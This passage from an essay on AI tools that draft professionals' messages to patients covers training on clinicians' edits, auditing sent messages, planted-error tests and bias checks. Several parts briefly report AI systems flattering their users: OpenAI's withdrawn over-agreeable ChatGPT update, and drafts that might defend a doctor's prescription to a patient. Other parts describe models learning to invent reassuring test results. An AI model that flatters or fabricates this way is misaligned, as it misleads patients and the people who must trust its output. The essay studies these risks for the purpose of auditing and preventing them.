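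Drafting tools collect users' edits during ordinary use, so vendors have an obvious reason to learn from them. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to do this without retraining the model. After each edit, a language model writes a short description of what the user seems to prefer, such as "bullet points". When a similar task comes up, the system retrieves these descriptions and adds them to the prompt. Users can read and correct the descriptions, which they can't do with a fine-tuned model's weights.

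Across 200 tasks, the method reduced editing by 31 per cent for summaries and 73 per cent for emails, compared with a system that learned nothing. But GPT-4 simulated the user, with fixed style preferences. A doctor who changes "three weeks" to "four weeks" is making a medical judgement about one patient, not expressing a style preference. A system that recorded the change as a preference for longer waits could harm the next patient.

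Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, describe three ways to train on edits. The developer can treat the edited text as the correct answer, treat it as the better of two replies, or train the model to minimise the amount of editing. Each works best under different conditions, so they train a model each way and then use the one whose replies users edit least. They assume that edits are of reasonable quality because "the user has a stake in solving their own problem". That is fair for someone writing their own email, but a doctor with 40 messages left also has a stake in getting through the inbox, which the patient doesn't share.

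Training on edits can also teach a model to make things up. Suppose a doctor adds "Your potassium was back to normal this morning" to a draft, based on a result the model never received. A model trained on that edit learns to supply reassuring test results without having seen any. *Actionable Feedback* (Jeong, Byun and colleagues, 2026) examined AI-drafted notes from 30,000 consultations after clinicians had edited them. It estimates that more than 45 per cent of the edited notes contained at least one addition that the model's input didn't support.

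Their remedy is to filter clinicians' edits before training, undoing changes that the input doesn't support or that reflect one clinician's taste. In their experiments, training on raw edits brought the output closer to what clinicians wrote but also increased unsupported content. Filtering kept much of the improvement and largely avoided the unsupported content. The experiments used hospital discharge summaries with simulated edits, because real edits aren't publicly available, so the method still needs testing on messages to patients.

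Filtering can't account for edits that the professional should have made but didn't. The eye surgeon noticed that a draft gave the wrong waiting time for washing hair but didn't correct it, so the record looks like approval.

### The professional's approval and the recipient's interests

A system that learns from acceptance or edits gets its feedback from the professional who sends the message, not the recipient who is affected by it. In an invented example, a system can draft two kinds of reply to patients with nausea. Professionals accept the first, a reassuring reply, 60 per cent of the time, and patients who receive it take the right action 70 per cent of the time. The second asks a question before giving advice. Professionals accept it only 40 per cent of the time, perhaps because a question brings another message to answer, but patients who receive it take the right action 90 per cent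 of the time. Training on acceptance will favour the reassuring reply.

Multiplying the two rates doesn't change the order. Out of 100 patients, 42 would do the right thing after an accepted smooth draft and 36 after an accepted question. But this leaves out the patients whose doctor rejected the draft and wrote a reply. If those replies lead to the right action 80 per cent of the time, the totals are:

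smooth draft: (60 × 0.7) + (40 × 0.8) = 74 patients

draft with a question: (40 × 0.9) + (60 × 0.8) = 84 patients

The draft with a question is better for patients as long as the doctors' own replies work more than 30 per cent of the time. It also takes more of the doctors' time, since they have to write 60 replies themselves instead of 40 and then deal with the answers to the questions. A hospital might reasonably decide that ten more patients doing the right thing is worth that time, but it couldn't tell from acceptance data alone that it had this choice.

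Professionals' approval is still some evidence that a draft is good. They care about their patients and can get into trouble for bad advice, and the drafts that Stanford's clinicians chose had far fewer detected errors than those they discarded. Replies that ask questions aren't always better, either. One of the Dartmouth clinicians answered a message about itchy eyes with six questions, and a system rewarded for asking might ask patients for facts already in their records. Professionals' approval and patients' interests conflict most when the better draft makes more work for the professional and the harm from the worse one goes unseen.

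Training on approval can also produce flattery, which AI researchers call sycophancy. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT that had made it too agreeable, and later said extra training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. In a drafting tool, flattery would be harder to spot because the text addresses someone else. Suppose a patient reports dizziness after starting a new tablet. The doctor who prescribed it may prefer a draft with the line "This is still the best option for you" to one that mentions the tablet as a possible cause. That line would flatter the doctor by defending the prescription to the patient, even though it contains no praise. There seems to be no published test of whether drafting tools learn to do this.

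Developers could limit these problems by letting professionals' edits determine the greeting, length and layout of drafts but not their medical content. Other clinicians, who won't have to answer the patient's next message, could judge whether a draft should ask about chest pain or mention warning signs. This would cost more than using the free feedback from edits, and those clinicians would disagree with one another.

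### Training on what happens to the recipient

A more direct approach is to train on outcomes, such as whether the patient understood the reply, took the medicine correctly or ended up in hospital. But outcomes arrive late and have many causes, and a simple measure can reward the wrong thing. If the system loses points whenever a patient goes to the emergency department, it will learn not to send people there, including those who need to go.

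Serious harm is also rare, so learning from it takes many messages. Suppose one version of a system leads to serious harm after one reply in 1,000 and another after two in 1,000. By a standard calculation, a trial would need about 23,500 replies from each to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. By comparison, the 27 Wisconsin physicians used 1,327 drafts in eight months.

Asking recipients is faster. A hospital could follow some replies with a single question, such as "Do you know what to do next?" But patients can feel sure about bad advice, and a system trained on their answers might learn to sound confident. A better signal might be whether the patient had to write again about the same problem, although patients who give up on getting an answer won't write again either.

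Outcome data also raise privacy problems, because someone has to link each message to the patient's later visits, prescriptions and test results. A hospital may already hold these records, but a vendor that wants to train on them would need access to much more than the messages.

### Crisis Text Line and Loris

A company can also train its product on conversations that people had with another organisation to get help. Crisis Text Line is an American nonprofit whose volunteers support people in distress by text message. It spun off a company called Loris, which sold software to help customer service agents communicate with more empathy. In January 2022 Politico reported that Crisis Text Line, which owned a stake in Loris, had given the company anonymised data from its conversations, and that Loris had used the data to develop its product.

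Crisis Text Line defended the arrangement by saying that it had removed identifying details and that its terms of service disclosed the data sharing. It also hoped that Loris would help fund its work. But within days of the report, it stopped sharing data and asked Loris to delete the data it had received.

Removing names makes it harder to recognise who wrote a message, but it doesn't address the objection that people who texted about suicide were trying to get help, not to improve a company's handling of complaints. A link to the terms of service is also poor evidence that someone in a crisis consented. The arrangement may not have harmed any texter, but people who fear such uses may say less to a counsellor or not write at all.

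A hospital has a stronger case for training a model on its own portal messages than a vendor that collects messages from many hospitals, since the hospital's tool serves the same patients. The vendor's case is weaker still if it uses the messages to build products for other industries. The Dartmouth researchers kept real messages on a secure server and used commercial models only with the partly synthetic ones.

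### Developers' rules about third parties

The companies that build the underlying models also train them to follow general rules of behaviour. The main public examples are OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) and the constitution for Anthropic's Claude models, which came out on 21 January 2026, according to Lawfare. Several of their rules apply to ghostwriting a professional's message, but these mostly concern the person using the model.

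Both documents set out whose instructions the model should follow. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists OpenAI, developers and users. Anthropic lists itself, the operators who build products on its models, and users, and calls them principals. In a hospital, the vendor or hospital is the developer or operator, and the clinician is the user. The patient is a third party, whose message is material for the model to work on. If the hospital tells the model to use a positive tone and a patient writes "Please be blunt with me", the hospital's instruction normally takes priority.

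The honesty rules have a similar gap. By default, OpenAI's model should not mislead the user, who here is the clinician. Anthropic's honesty rules cover what Claude sincerely asserts, but not text it writes on request to express someone else's position. One reason the constitution gives for these rules, quoted in thezvi's *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, is that "people need to be able to trust what AIs like Claude are telling us". But a patient who believes the doctor wrote the message doesn't know that Claude is telling them anything.

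Anthropic comes closer to protecting the recipient in another part of the constitution, where it asks Claude to act as a conscientious professional would. That includes not harming or deceiving third parties on a principal's behalf. The rule could cover a drafted line such as "I was thinking about you after Tuesday's session", which Claude could leave out or mark for the therapist to confirm. In other cases, Anthropic wants Claude to weigh the values at stake when deciding how to avoid harm, so what Claude will do may be hard to predict.

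Under the constitution, Claude should also care about the wellbeing of people who aren't its principals. In a negotiation, for example, it should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing their interests. This is appropriate when a company writes to a customer who wants a refund, but not when a doctor writes to a patient, whose interests the doctor is supposed to put first.

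OpenAI's document mentions third parties mainly as people the model must not help to harm. OpenAI also says it aims to optimise for users' benefit, not revenue. If the user is a customer service agent with a sales target, a draft that pushes an expensive plan may benefit the user at the customer's expense. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe an August 2026 update that clarifies how models should handle false or unsupported premises. The update could help a patient who mistakenly writes that the doctor told them to double a dose, provided the model can see the real instructions.

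A hospital can partly close these gaps by stating in the prompt that drafts must serve the patient's interests, even when that means more work for the clinician. If the hospital later trains the system using records of which drafts clinicians accept, it would need to check that new drafts still follow that instruction.

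## How to audit messages that reach people through someone else

Testing the drafting model alone can't show whether its messages are safe for the people who receive them. For a patient who needs urgent care, the draft "Call us if it hasn't improved by Monday" does no harm if the clinician changes it to "Go to hospital now". A draft with the correct advice to go to hospital can still fail if the clinician softens it or the patient doesn't open it until the next morning. An audit therefore has to cover the draft, the review, the message as sent and what the recipient does.

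| Layer | What to record | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts before review | The incoming message, the prompt and the draft | Serious errors, omissions and differences between groups of recipients |
| Review | Edits, time spent, whether the reviewer opened the record | Share of errors corrected, and sound advice made worse |
| Messages as sent | The final text and whether it began as a draft | Serious errors, compared with replies written without a draft |
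| Recipients | Answers to follow-up questions, later contacts, complaints | Whether they understood the advice and acted on it in time |

Most research covers only part of such an audit. Guo and colleagues found that studies of drafting tools commonly measure message length and how much clinicians edit. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* covered 23 studies and found no agreed way to evaluate drafts. Measures of editing, including edit-F1, don't show whether the edits made the message safer. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for validating AI in drug development, treats human review as a safeguard that needs its own evidence.

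To check whether patients understood the advice they received, a hospital could ask a random sample of them "What will you do next, and by when?" and compare their answers with the advice. Complaints help to find individual failures but are a poor guide to how common they are. Patients who don't know that software wrote the first draft of a message can't mention this in a complaint, so staff who handle complaints need to be able to look up the draft.

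### The logs an audit needs

Auditors need the incoming message, the full prompt, the draft, the final text, and the versions of the model and prompt that produced the draft. They need the draft to tell whether an error came from the software or the clinician, and the prompt to tell whether the model ignored an allergy or never received it.

Hospitals can store most of this for large numbers of messages. Chen and colleagues studied drafts at Stanford and extracted 246,588 message threads from about three months. After cleaning, 146,681 sets of patient message, draft and final reply remained. The researchers also kept the prompts, but the fields they list don't include the model version or the time spent on review.

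These logs copy sensitive parts of the medical record into another place where someone could misuse them. American health privacy rules generally let hospitals use patients' information to check the quality of care, but only as much of it as the task requires. Removing names doesn't eliminate the risk. *A Secure User Interface for Preclinical Evaluation of AI* (Gleason, Kidu and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform at Johns Hopkins for testing AI on old portal messages. In a manual check, its masking software missed four of 82 identifying details and masked 17 items it should have left alone. The team therefore continued to treat masked messages as identifiable.

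A hospital could store the full text of messages where only auditors can read it, then delete it after a fixed period and keep only grades and counts. Messages involved in a complaint or lawsuit would be exempt from deletion. The period must be long enough for delayed harm to be discovered. An organisation may only be able to justify keeping a small sample of therapy messages.

Review times are also information about staff. If managers punish short review times, clinicians can leave messages open while they do something else, which will make the data useless.

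### Grading a random sample of sent messages

The auditor draws sent messages at random, including some that clinicians wrote without a draft, and removes any label that shows which messages began as drafts. Clinicians who had no part in the replies then grade them. Before seeing each reply, they should read the patient's message and record and write down how urgent the problem is, so that the reply doesn't anchor their judgement. If two people grade some of the messages independently, the auditor can see how much the grades depend on the grader.

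Graders need a definition of a severe error, such as advice that could plausibly lead to lasting injury or death. For lesser faults, they can adapt an existing list. Chen and colleagues' list has 59 types of error, and *Use of a Medical Communication Framework* also assesses how a draft responds to the patient's emotions.

If severe errors occur at a rate p, the chance of finding none in n randomly chosen messages is:

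chance of finding none = (1 − p)ⁿ

With a rate of 1 in 1,000 and a sample of 3,000, the chance is about 5 per cent. If graders find no severe errors in 3,000 messages, the hospital can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. The shortcut for this calculation is called the rule of three:

upper limit on the rate = 3 ÷ number of messages graded, if none has a severe error

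Three hundred clean messages support a rate below 1 in 100, and 30 support only a rate below 1 in 10.

A hospital that sends 100,000 drafted replies a year could still be sending nearly 100 severe errors, even if graders find none in a sample of 3,000. If they find one, the upper limit on the rate of severe errors rises to about 1 in 630. The rule also assumes that graders notice every severe error. If they notice only 80 per cent, a sample of 3,000 in which they find none supports a rate below 1 in 800. Grading the sample at three minutes a message would take one person 150 hours.

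The calculation works only for random samples. A physician found errors in 57 of 100 Stanford drafts, but Chen and colleagues had chosen half of that sample from drafts their automatic checker had flagged. The checker flagged only about a fifth of the full set of 1,570, so 57 per cent is not an estimate of the error rate for drafts in general.

Auditors may still want to grade extra messages about symptoms, where errors are more dangerous, but they must weight the results by each group's share of all messages. Suppose they grade 1,000 symptom messages and 1,000 others, and find four severe errors in the first group and one in the second. If symptom messages make up a tenth of the hospital's total, the overall rate is (0.1 × 0.4%) + (0.9 × 0.1%), or 0.13 per cent. Pooling the 2,000 messages without weighting would give 0.25 per cent.

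A language model could grade many more messages than people could, but the Stanford checker dangerously underreported faults in clinical reasoning. It found them in only 36 of the 100 drafts, while the physician found them in 54. It also found faults in communication in 32 drafts, twice as many as the physician. Such a checker can help choose which messages people read, but it shouldn't replace human reviewers.

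### What a high rate of unedited drafts means

A vendor may claim that its drafts are good because professionals send a high share of them unedited. In an invented example, two clinics each receive 1,000 drafts and send 900 unedited.

| | Clinic A | Clinic B |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts with a serious error | 10 | 100 |
| Serious errors corrected | 9 | 10 |
| Sound drafts edited for other reasons | 91 | 90 |
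| Drafts sent unedited | 900 | 900 |
| Serious errors that reach patients | 1 | 90 |

A clinic with good drafts and careful reviewers can have the same unedited rate as one with bad drafts and careless reviewers, as Wang and Wang also warn. The average amount of editing can mislead in the same way. In a pilot they cite, clinicians changed a median of 9 per cent of the text in AI-written consultation notes, although 5.3 per cent of the notes contained an error that could have caused serious or imminent harm if left uncorrected.

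Review time helps an auditor only a little, because five seconds may be enough for a two-line reply about parking. Blind grading of the unedited messages would distinguish the clinics, since it would find one serious error in Clinic A's 900 and 90 in Clinic B's. To measure the reviewers, an auditor can plant known errors and count how many they catch. If planted errors are about as hard to spot as real ones, Clinic A would catch about 90 per cent and Clinic B about 10 per cent. The auditor can also use the catch rate, with an estimate of how common errors are in the drafts, to fill in the missing number in the escaped-error calculation.

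### Planting known errors

Airports have used this method for years. Their software projects images of guns, knives and bombs onto X-rays of real bags and records whether the screener reports them. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 1.2 million such tests of 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. About 3 per cent of bags had a projected threat. Screeners who caught more of these were also more likely to catch the real prohibited items that testers tried to smuggle through, so the scores reflected a relevant skill. But screeners caught a larger share of the projected threats than of the real items, so the scores overstated how well they detected real threats.

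Ranking screeners with modest reliability took about 100 planted threats per screener, and more when the images were easy. Buser and colleagues recommend a higher standard of reliability for decisions that affect someone's job, and meeting it took between 159 and 324 planted threats per screener. Few clinicians review enough drafts to be tested that many times. The 27 physicians in the Wisconsin pilot used an average of 49 drafts each in eight months, and planting errors in 3 per cent of those would give between one and two tests per physician. A hospital should therefore use planted errors to assess a department or a tool, not individual clinicians.

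Realistic errors are hard to write. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes planting 100 errors in psychology papers to test AI reviewers. The first set was too easy, and making realistic ones required deleting text as well as inserting mistakes. An auditor testing clinicians could likewise delete "Go to the emergency department if you become short of breath" from a sound draft. Because omissions are harder to catch, a test made only of wrong doses would probably overstate how well clinicians catch errors.

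The test also needs sound drafts, because a reviewer who rejects everything will catch every error. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, recommend a standard measure of how well people tell the two apart:

d′ = z(share of errors caught) − z(share of sound drafts wrongly rejected)

The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve. A reviewer who catches 80 per cent of errors and wrongly rejects 10 per cent of sound drafts has a d′ of 2.1. One who catches 95 per cent but wrongly rejects 60 per cent has a d′ of 1.4. In Gan and Gan's example, a test with 100 faulty and 100 sound cases has a standard error of about 0.25, so it could barely distinguish these two reviewers. They also point out that planted errors measure only how well people detect the kinds of error someone thought to plant.

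### Keeping planted errors away from patients

The safest test uses invented patients in a copy of the inbox that can't send anything. Reviewers will know they are being tested, though, and will probably read more carefully than they would at nine in the evening with 40 messages left. A test in the live inbox is more realistic, but a reviewer could miss the false statement and send it to a patient.

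Airports handle this by telling the screener at once that the threat was planted and making them examine the bag again without it. A hospital could do the same when a clinician clicks send, by holding the message, revealing the error and showing the original draft. Several further safeguards would be needed:

- The system should hold every outgoing reply in that conversation, because a clinician might copy the planted sentence into a blank reply.
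- If the software fails, the message should stay unsent and a named person should get an alert.
- Messages about possible emergencies should be excluded, since even a short delay could matter.
- The clinician should write the final reply from the original draft, because a planted "wait three weeks" could still influence someone who corrected it to two.

Patients haven't agreed to this small risk, so an ethics committee should review any live test, and the hospital should first show that the block works on invented patients. Clinicians should know that planted drafts will appear, but not when. Buser and colleagues describe another danger in airports, where screeners may assume a bag is safe once they learn from the system that it contains no planted threat. Clinicians who find one planted error should still check the original draft for real ones.

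### Changing only who the recipient is

To test for unequal treatment, an auditor can write several versions of a message that differ only in the patient's stated race, sex, age or language, and compare the AI's drafts. *Can AI Relate* (Gabriel, Puri and colleagues, 2024) used this method with 11 requests for mental health support from Reddit. The altered versions stated or hinted that the writer was a Black or white man or woman. Software scored the replies for empathy. GPT-4's average scores ranged only from 0.47 to 0.55 across the versions, compared with 0.53 for the unchanged posts. Scores for replies from paid volunteers varied more, from 0.34 to 0.54.

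The gap was wider in a larger set of real posts, where GPT-4's replies scored 2 to 13 per cent lower for people it took to be Black than for people whose race it couldn't infer. The real posts also differed in subject and style, so race may not explain the gap. But the edited posts may have lacked cues that appear in people's own writing. An audit should therefore also vary style, especially since *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) found that models changed their treatment recommendations more than clinicians did when only gender or writing style changed.

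A model can also give different answers to exactly the same message, so the auditor needs to know how often this happens:

change linked to the recipient = share of answers that change when the detail changes − share that change when nothing does

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports that adding a demographic phrase changed 20.3 per cent of six models' answers to medical questions. Some of those changes may be noise. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, cite a study in which six models changed their chosen action in 2.5 to 23.7 per cent of exact reruns. The tasks differed, so we can't subtract those rates from the 20.3 per cent.

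Young and Matthews tested 17 models in 24 configurations on written pain cases, changing the patient's race and sex either openly or through a name. None of the 1,386 comparisons in their larger study remained significant after correction for the number of tests. This doesn't prove that models treat everyone alike, since the smaller study could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in opioid decisions. The choice of model and settings mattered far more than the patient's race or sex, with the same white male reference patient receiving the higher opioid dose in 6 to 93 per cent of responses. A hospital therefore has to test the exact system it uses.

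The free text in a plan can differ even when the treatment doesn't. For *Profile-associated financial and access-related framing in LLM-generated pediatric asthma referral plans* (2026), Liu, Yang and colleagues asked seven models for referral plans for a five-year-old, changing only the name and address. For a child in Palo Alto, a wealthy Californian city, the plans used 2.00 words or phrases about cost and insurance per 1,000 words when the child was called Liam Miller and 2.94 when he was called DeShawn Washington. For an address in Indianola, Mississippi, the figures were 4.73 and 5.54. Families may welcome help with costs, but assuming from a name that a family is poor could be insulting. The study used one name per group, so it can't separate the effect of race from that of the particular names.

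Some differences are correct, such as asking a young woman with nausea about pregnancy, so clinicians must judge whether each one is justified. Auditors need to compare service as well as wording. In a study of 341,836 patients, Rotenstein, Hardy and colleagues found that Black, Hispanic and Spanish-preferring patients were less likely to get a reply within one business day (*Patient-Physician Messaging by Race, Ethnicity, Insurance Type, and Preferred Language*, 2025). Stanford's early pilot produced no drafts for messages in languages other than English. If drafts speed up replies only in English, they could widen this gap even if none of them contains biased wording. None of the 17 studies that Wang and Wang reviewed included a working assessment of equity.

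### Commercial steering and silent updates

To detect a sponsor's influence, like that in the Practice Fusion case, an auditor has to compare many drafts. The most direct check is to run the same test messages with and without each instruction that serves a commercial purpose. If the clinic's usual prompt produces 150 drafts out of 500 that recommend a visit, and removing a line about filling appointments lowers that to 100, the line is very probably the cause of the difference. To find a slant that comes from the model itself, the auditor can compare the drafts with replies from clinicians who haven't seen them. Because a hospital can't test the effect of an instruction it doesn't know about, contracts should require vendors to disclose any instruction that a third party has paid for.

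Audits also go out of date. *Assessing Racial and Ethnic Bias in Text Generation by Large Language Models* warns that updates to a model may change its results. A hospital can detect such changes by running a fixed set of test messages every week and after every announced update, then checking whether the new drafts differ from earlier ones by more than the system's usual variation. It should keep some of the test messages secret so that the vendor can't tune the system to them.

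A hospital should decide in advance what it will do after a bad result. Wang and Wang propose stop rules that apply however large the average benefit is. For example, if a message reached a patient without the required approval, staff might go back to releasing every message by hand. Someone needs the authority to pause the tool without waiting for a committee.

### Existing guidance and testing platforms

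In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies, published voluntary guidance. It asks hospitals to monitor AI tools after launch, assess bias and report safety incidents confidentially. The guidance covers AI in general, so each hospital still has to choose its own sample sizes and error limits for drafted messages.

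A US federal rule finalised around the start of 2024 requires suppliers of certified health record software to tell users about the predictive tools they provide, including how they tested those tools for fairness. It is unclear whether a drafted reply counts as the output of such a tool. In December 2025 the government proposed removing these requirements, so hospitals are safer writing the disclosures they need into their contracts.

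A hospital can build its own testing platform, as Johns Hopkins did. Gleason and colleagues ran 6,941 old messages through it without touching the live record system. They fixed the version of GPT-4.1 and numbered each version of the prompts so that they could repeat a test. They estimated the cost at no more than about 4.4 cents a message, or about $130 for 3,000. But the platform can't yet import patients' demographic details, and because it is separate from the inbox, it can't be used to study how clinicians review drafts or what patients do.

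Call centres already do much of what an audit requires. They commonly record conversations, and supervisors score a sample against a checklist. Adding the AI's suggestion to each record would show whether the AI or the agent introduced a mistake. The checklist might need to change too, because a fluent draft can score well for courtesy while promising a refund the company doesn't give.

### Who should carry out the audit

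| Auditor | Access | Independence |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | The prompts and the system, and often drafts from many customers, but seldom what happened to recipients | Low, because it sells the tool |
| Deploying organisation | Messages, records, staff and recipients, but not always the prompts | Moderate, because it chose the tool and may be liable |
| Outsider | Whatever the other two allow | Potentially high, depending on who pays and who controls publication |

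Outsiders without access to a hospital's drafting tool can test only public products. Liu and colleagues used ordinary chatbot websites, where they couldn't see hidden instructions or the exact model behind each answer, so their results may not apply to the hospital's tool. A practical arrangement is for the hospital to keep the logs, an outsider to draw the sample and oversee the grading, and the vendor to explain and fix the faults. The outsider should have the right to publish the results, with patients' details removed.

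A practice with three doctors can't grade 3,000 messages. *Beyond Time Saved* suggests that clinicians who use AI to write notes should write their own short version of about one note in 20 before looking at the AI's. A doctor could do the same with replies, and a colleague could check those about new symptoms or bad news. If the practice graded 150 random messages a year and found no severe errors, it could claim only that the rate of severe errors was below 1 in 50. Twenty practices using the same tool could pool their results to reach 3,000, but the combined figure would be an average, so it could look good even if nobody at one practice read the drafts.
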